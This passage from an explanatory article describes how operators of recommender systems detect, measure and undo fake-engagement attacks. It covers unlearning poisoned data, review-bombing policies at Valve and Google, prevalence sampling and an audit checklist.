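Many platforms respond to an attack by closing the accounts, but the fake engagement can remain, and a recommender that counts it will continue to do so. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026) describes a test by NATO's Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, which buys fake likes, comments, views, shares and followers each year to see how platforms respond. The Russian network VKontakte removed 96% of the accounts that had delivered the fake engagement, yet 70% of the engagement was still there four weeks after the purchase. Bluesky removed 55% of the accounts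 and none of the engagement.

By then, genuine users have also reacted to the false recommendations. In *Is seeing believing?* (2003), the experiment that Lam and Riedl cited, Cosley and colleagues found that people tended to shift their ratings towards the prediction they were shown, whether or not it was accurate.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an item has 10 honest ratings averaging 3.0, and an attacker adds 20 fake ratings of 5. Then 30 real customers see the inflated prediction and rate the item 3.4 on average, when they would otherwise have averaged 3.0. The overall average is 3.87. Deleting the fake ratings lowers it to 3.3, which is still 0.3 too high because of the real customers' ratings, which the operator has no reason to delete. The operator can hide the prediction while people rate the item, so that new ratings gradually dilute the biased ones. Cosley and colleagues also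 found that users can detect a system that manipulates predictions, so some may already trust the site less.

The same thing happens with joint visits. If 500 fake joint visits put a lamp beside a popular kettle, some real shoppers will click from the kettle to the lamp. Once 300 have done so, the lamp may still qualify for the list even after the operator deletes every fake visit. If the event log records how each user reached an item, the operator can exclude clicks that started from the false link.

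Discounting suspect interactions is better than deleting them because the records stay in storage and the operator can restore them after a successful appeal. To discount them, the operator sets their weight to zero in the training data and in everything calculated from them, such as average ratings, view counts and bestseller lists. If the attacker used a stolen account or forged requests, the operator discounts only the false actions and keeps the rest of the owner's history.

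### Removing the effect from the model

A system that counts joint visits can recalculate its lists, but a trained model remains influenced by the fake profiles until the operator retrains it. Restoring a version saved before the attack is the quickest repair, but that version lacks newer items and recent behaviour, so it works best as a stopgap while a new model trains on the cleaned data.

Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a model without retraining it from scratch, which can take a long time for a large model. *Membership Inference Attacks on Recommender System* (2025), a survey of privacy attacks and defences, distinguishes exact methods, which remove the influence completely, from approximate ones, which try to come close to doing so.

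Most exact methods for recommenders split the data into parts, train a small model on each part and combine the results. To remove one user's influence, the operator retrains only the model for the part that contains that user. Using more parts makes retraining faster, but each model captures fewer of the shared tastes that collaborative filtering depends on, so recommendations get worse.

This design works much better for one person's privacy request than for cleaning up after an attack. If 200 fake accounts are spread at random over 100 parts, about 87 parts will contain at least one, and the operator has to retrain nearly everything. Grouping accounts by the date they opened would put most of the fake accounts from a recent attack into a few parts, though nobody seems to have tested whether the recommendations would stay good.

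Approximate methods change the trained model directly. *A Survey on Recommendation Unlearning* (2024) explains that methods from other kinds of machine learning don't transfer easily, because a recommender's users and items depend on one another. In matrix factorisation, for example, deleting a fake user's list of numbers doesn't undo the shift that the fake ratings caused in the target item's list. Existing methods therefore mostly adjust these lists.

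Recent tests have become more realistic. *Towards a Real-World Aligned Benchmark for Unlearning in Recommender Systems* (2025) criticises earlier tests for deleting 5% or more of the data at once. At Bol, a European online shop with over 13 million users, that would mean forgetting at least 650,000 people, whereas a security team is more likely to send many small requests. Removing 200 fake accounts would affect about 0.0015% of Bol's users.

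*ERASE* (2026) includes a scenario in which spam equal to 1% of the training data has to be removed in batches of 256 fake users. Some unlearning methods could not be applied to some of the models, and some runs diverged (the adjustments never settled). The break-even time sets a deadline for removing spam, since every extra day adds to the seller's profit. *ERASE* treats spam removal as having no strict deadline because no privacy rule sets one.

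The test in *Neighborhood-Aware Unlearning for Generative Recommendation* (2026) most closely matches the problem an operator faces. The researchers added bandwagon profiles equal in number to 1% of the real users to promote an obscure, moderately popular or popular item. They then compared the repaired model with one retrained on data that had never contained the attack. An operator can run the same comparison before relying on an unlearning method. *Obliviate* (2026) adds unlikely items to the histories of 20% of the real users and then removes those items, so its test is more relevant to forged requests than to fake accounts.

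All these tests start with a complete list of what to forget, but a real operator has only the fakes that its detector caught. Schoepf and Foster (2024), in *Potion*, point out that when some of the poisoned data remains unidentified, even full retraining can bring the attack back. Their work is not about recommenders, but the problem is the same. If a detector finds 9,000 of 10,000 fake accounts, the retrained model still learns from the other 1,000.

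Results for one attack may not hold for another. *MUBox* (2025), an evaluation of unlearning in image classifiers, found that how well the methods removed poisoned data varied a lot with the type and setting of the attack. One method kept the model accurate after unlearning 2,500 poisoned examples, but not after unlearning 5,000.

An operator who already retrains every day or week therefore has little use for unlearning. Unlearning is worth testing when a full training run takes so long that the attacker would profit before it finishes, and a cap on the target item can't contain the damage.

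### Checking, appeals and records

A repair is complete when the recommendations match what they would have been without the fake profiles, which the operator can check by comparing saved lists. The figures below are invented and continue the knife example.

| Stage | Lists with the knife | Lists with a rival's knife |
|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| During the attack | 2.0% | 0.3% |
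| Accounts closed, same model | 2.0% | 0.3% |
| Model retrained without the fake accounts | 0.6% | 0.7% |
| Clicks from the false recommendations also left out | 0.2% | 0.9% |

The operator should check the items that fell as well as the one that rose. The rival's column is easy to overlook, but the rival lost two-thirds of its places because of the attack. If the target stays high after retraining, there may be more fake accounts to find. The temporary cap must be off during this test, or it will hide the remaining effect.

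The operator should tell people when it restricts their account or item and give them a way to object. A different member of staff should hear the appeal, because the first investigator has already reached a conclusion. Steamworks' *User Reviews*, Valve's guidance for developers who sell games on Steam, invites them to send a link and a short explanation if they disagree with a decision about a review they flagged. A small site could run a similar process by email. People may never notice that the operator has given their ratings less weight, so it can't rely on them to report its mistakes.

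The case record should include the dates of the first fake interaction, the alarm, the cap and the repair. Suppose the alarm came on day 4, the cap on day 5, and the lists returned to normal on day 12. The cap ended the knife's extra sales on day 5, but the time to undo was 12 days because the rival was still losing places until day 12. The record should also include which evidence settled the case and which checks the attacker passed.

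### Organised users who are real

The procedure above assumes that the accounts are fake, but a campaign by real customers can move a rating just as far. Two well-known decisions show how hard it is to find a fair rule for such campaigns.

In March 2019, Valve announced that it would exclude "off-topic review bombs" from Steam's review scores (the statement is reproduced in Shacknews' *Valve to remove off-topic review bombs from Steam scores*). Valve reasoned that the score should represent how likely a future buyer is to be happy with the game. When its staff decide that a wave of negative reviews is unrelated to that, they mark the period, tell the developer and leave every review from that period out of the score. The reviews stay on the site, and users can choose to include them in the score they see.

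After some debate, Valve's staff chose to treat protests over copy protection and licence terms as off-topic, reasoning that the average player cares less about these issues and that players who do care can read the reviews. Valve nevertheless tells developers on Steamworks that customers' views on business practices are "all valid feedback". An individual complaint of this kind therefore counts towards the score, but may be excluded if it is posted during a protest.

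Rock Paper Shotgun's *Valve to remove "off topic" review bombs from Steam user scores* objected that the rule depended on what Valve considered off-topic. The Next Web's *Valve warns of collateral damage in campaign against Steam review bombs* (2019) criticized the rule for also hiding reviews by players who took no part in the protest. Valve acknowledged this, but replied that its staff couldn't read every review and that the distortions are temporary.

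Leaving out a whole week of reviews can distort a recent score much more than a lifetime one. Steam shows both, one for a game's lifetime and one for the last 30 days. Suppose a game normally gets 100 reviews a week, 80% of them positive. In one week, 2,000 people post reviews to protest about a licence, and a faulty update also cuts the positive share of the ordinary reviews to 40%. Without the protest reviews, the score for that week and the three before it should be 70%. Leaving out the entire week gives 80%, which hides the faulty update from buyers, although a lifetime score based on 10,000 reviews would hardly change. As a compromise that takes less work, staff could read a random 100 reviews from the period and estimate how many are about the product.

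A low score can also affect recommendations. According to Steamworks, Steam is less likely to feature a game whose score falls below 40%, so a protest can work as a demotion attack even if all the participants are real. Steamworks adds that Valve hasn't seen a correlation between review bombs and purchases. It gives no figures, and the rule itself may have prevented some of the harm.

In January 2021, Google went further and removed at least 100,000 negative reviews of Robinhood, a trading app that had stopped its users from buying shares in GameStop and other companies promoted by a Reddit forum. The app's rating on Google's store had fallen from about four stars to one within a day. Gizmodo's *Google Deletes 100,000 Negative Reviews of Robinhood App From Angry Users* reports that Google cited its rules against "coordinated or inorganic reviews". Google stopped replying when Gizmodo asked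 how reviews by people with an obvious reason to be upset could be inorganic.

In *Robinhood’s wrecked app rating was rescued by Google and Apple*, Input reports that Google said its systems remove spam regardless of the rating or content, and pointed to recent one-star reviews that were still visible. Slashdot's *Google Deletes Nearly 100,000 Negative Reviews of Robinhood App* (2021) quotes Google as saying it acted only where it felt confident that reviews broke its policy against manipulating ratings. Input found the claim of coordination somewhat credible, because people who had never used the app could have downloaded it just to complain.

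That is a good reason to remove those people's reviews, but not the reviews of customers who couldn't buy shares. Those customers' complaint was relevant by Valve's test, since a future user would want to know whether the app might stop them from trading. Google didn't publish how many of the 100,000 reviews came from each group.

Wirzburger (2026), in *What Review Bombing Tells Us About the Future of Dissent*, criticizes both companies more broadly. He argues that some customers consider a firm's labour practices or politics part of what they are buying, and that a platform can't decide for them that these things don't matter. He thinks vague terms such as "off-topic" and "inauthentic" protect companies more than customers, though he accepts that the vagueness is partly meant to stop people from getting round the rules. An operator can avoid much of this problem by publishing its definition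 and past decisions while keeping its detection thresholds private.

The operator of a recommender can respond more gently than Google. It can leave the reviews up but keep them out of the training data, count each person once, and check who used the product. The same rule should cover campaigns of praise. Valve's definition of a review bomb includes only attempts to lower a score, so it wouldn't cover fans who organise to raise one.

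### What removal counts leave out

Companies usually present their protection by reporting how much they have removed. NewsIreland.EU's *Trustpilot removes 7.8 million fake reviews* (2026) reports that the review site Trustpilot removed 7.8 million fake reviews in 2025, or 11% of the 70 million it received, and that automated systems caught more than 90% of the fakes. In 2024 it removed 4.5 million. SalesTechStar's *Trustpilot Trust Report* reports that 61 million reviews were posted that year, so removals rose from roughly 7% to 11% of the total.

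The increase could mean that more fakes arrived, that Trustpilot became better at finding them, or that it removed more genuine reviews by mistake. The counts also don't show how many fakes it missed. The published figures would be the same whether it missed half a million and caught 94% of all fakes, or missed five million and caught 61%. The 90% caught automatically is likewise a share of only the fakes Trustpilot found, since it can't count the others.

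Some fake reviews appear to have got past Trustpilot's checks. The British consumer group Which? found a business on the site with a warning for misleading behaviour and a score of 4.9 out of 5 from 974 reviews. People who had never reviewed another business had left 91% of its five-star ratings. After Which? contacted Trustpilot, the company removed suspected fakes from businesses linked to the investigation. A few examples can't show how common such cases are, and estimating that requires a random sample.

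### Estimating how much fake activity remains

Prevalence is the share of all live interactions that are fake. An operator can estimate it by having trained reviewers investigate a random sample of interactions, including those no detector flagged.

Suppose reviewers check 2,000 interactions and find 12 fakes, or 0.6%. Another random sample would probably give a slightly different number, so the result needs an interval. A standard formula, the Wilson interval, is:

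(p + z² ÷ 2n ± z × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n + z² ÷ 4n²)) ÷ (1 + z² ÷ n)

Here p is 0.006, n is 2,000, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The interval is about 0.3% to 1.0%. On a site with 10 million interactions a month, that is about 30,000 to 100,000 fakes. If the next sample contains 8 fakes instead of 12, the operator can't conclude that the protection has improved, because chance alone often produces a difference of that size. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many checks.

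The formula assumes that the reviewers are always right. If they sometimes err, the correction is:

true share = (share marked fake − share of genuine interactions wrongly marked) ÷ (share of fakes caught − share of genuine interactions wrongly marked)

| Fakes that reviewers catch | Genuine interactions they wrongly mark | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 0.6% | 0.3% to 1.0% |
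| 60% | 0% | 1.0% | 0.6% to 1.7% |
| 100% | 0.3% | 0.3% | under 0.1% to 0.7% |
| 60% | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.1% to 1.2% |

Even an error rate as low as 0.3% would account for about 6 of the 12 fakes. An operator who doesn't know which row applies knows only that the true share is between almost zero and 1.7%. To find out which row applies, the operator can mix known fakes and known genuine interactions into the reviewers' work without telling them which are which. The error rates from this test are also estimates, which widens the range further.

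A low average can also hide a concentrated attack. If all the fakes promote items in one small category, customers there will see far more manipulation than the 0.6% average. Sampling new items, obscure items and the most competitive categories separately would show this.

### Speed, mistakes and prices

An operator should report the slowest times to undo an attack as well as the median. Even then, the figures will look too good, because they leave out attacks that nobody has found yet.

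Appeals give some information about false positives. Suppose a site restricts 10,000 accounts, 500 people appeal, and staff accept 100 of the appeals. The site made at least 100 mistakes, or 1% of the restrictions, but many innocent people may not have appealed. To estimate how many, staff can review a random 200 of the accounts that didn't appeal. A fall in appeals doesn't show that the site is making fewer mistakes if the form has become harder to find.

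The price of fake accounts helps show how well the protection works. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues found that a fake Instagram account cost 0.8 euro cents and a fake VKontakte account cost 71.5 cents. They interpret a high price partly as a sign that a platform makes accounts harder to create. Demand can also raise prices, as it did for some accounts before elections, so a steady rise over a year is better evidence of protection than a single jump.

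The operator should track the price of buying the specific signals its recommender counts. X was the most expensive platform for a standard basket of likes, comments, views and followers, yet €10 bought 156,000 views there. A high basket price therefore doesn't show that a site whose recommendations depend on views is expensive to manipulate.

### Buying fake engagement as a test

An operator can also test its protection by buying fake engagement for an item of its own. Unlike in a real attack, the operator knows when the fake engagement started, so it can measure the true time to undo. The test also includes the fakes that every detector missed.

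The NATO centre's test ran from September to November 2025. The researchers published 126 posts from 28 accounts on seven platforms and bought engagement for them from ten providers. They put the cost at €252, though they give the same total for a separate test with advertisements. They traced the engagement to 30,011 fake accounts.

| Platform | Fake accounts removed after five weeks | Fake engagement left after four weeks |
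|---|---|---|
| VKontakte | 96% | 70% |
| X | 82% | 43% |
| YouTube | 55% | 56% |
| Bluesky | 55% | 100% |
| Facebook | 39% | 79% |
| Instagram | 22% | 84% |
| TikTok | 4% | 68% or 83% (the text and table differ) |

On average, platforms removed 50% of the accounts, up from 13% in 2024. Delivery also slowed, with about 76.5% of the orders arriving within three days, down from 96%. This is progress, but most platforms still left most of the engagement in place for four weeks, far longer than the 13 days a cheap attack needed to break even in the earlier example.

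The researchers reported a sample of the fake accounts, and five days later no platform had removed more than a quarter of them. TikTok removed the fake activity from posts the researchers showed it, but left similar activity on the others. An operator's own test will therefore be misleading if the abuse team knows which items are in it.

The test measured whether fake engagement survived, but not whether it changed anyone's recommendations. An operator can measure both, because it can see how many recommendation lists include the test item. The engagement in the test also came from openly advertised services, and a careful attacker's fake engagement may last longer.

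Buying fake engagement to test the protection gives money to the people who sell it and may break the law, so the operator should get legal advice first. The test should be small and use an item that no customer can buy. Afterwards, the operator must remove the test data from the model, which is also good practice for repairing the damage from a real attack.

### A checklist for an audit

Someone auditing a platform can use the questions below.

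| Question | Evidence to ask for | Cause for concern |
|---|---|---|
| Whose actions can change other people's recommendations? | A list of every signal the model uses, with its weight | Anonymous visits count as much as purchases |
| Can staff trace and undo the effect of an account? | A demonstration with the event log and a saved model | Training records have no link to accounts or sessions |
| When does an attack start to pay? | The break-even calculation and the starting date it gives | It predates the last change to sign-up |
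| How far can fake profiles move the lists? | The latest simulation, with results for obscure items | The team measured only overall accuracy |
| Does anyone act on alarms for individual items? | The last 20 alarms, with dates and decisions | Most alarms have no decision |
| How often is the detector right? | A manual check of 200 randomly chosen flagged accounts | Automatic bans without such a check |
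| Do closed accounts still affect the model? | The list of closed accounts and the current training data | The lists overlap, or nobody can compare them |
| How long do repairs take? | Case records that start from the first fake interaction | The count starts at the alarm |
| Did the recommendations recover? | Lists from before, during and after an attack | The case ended when the accounts closed |
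| How much fake activity remains? | A random sample, with its interval and the reviewers' error rates | Only a count of removals |
| What happens to people treated as fake by mistake? | Appeals accepted, and a check of people who didn't appeal | Nobody tells users about restrictions |
| How does the site treat organised genuine users? | A published rule and past decisions | The rule covers only criticism |
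| Does bought engagement survive? | A year of prices and an unannounced test | The abuse team knew about the test |
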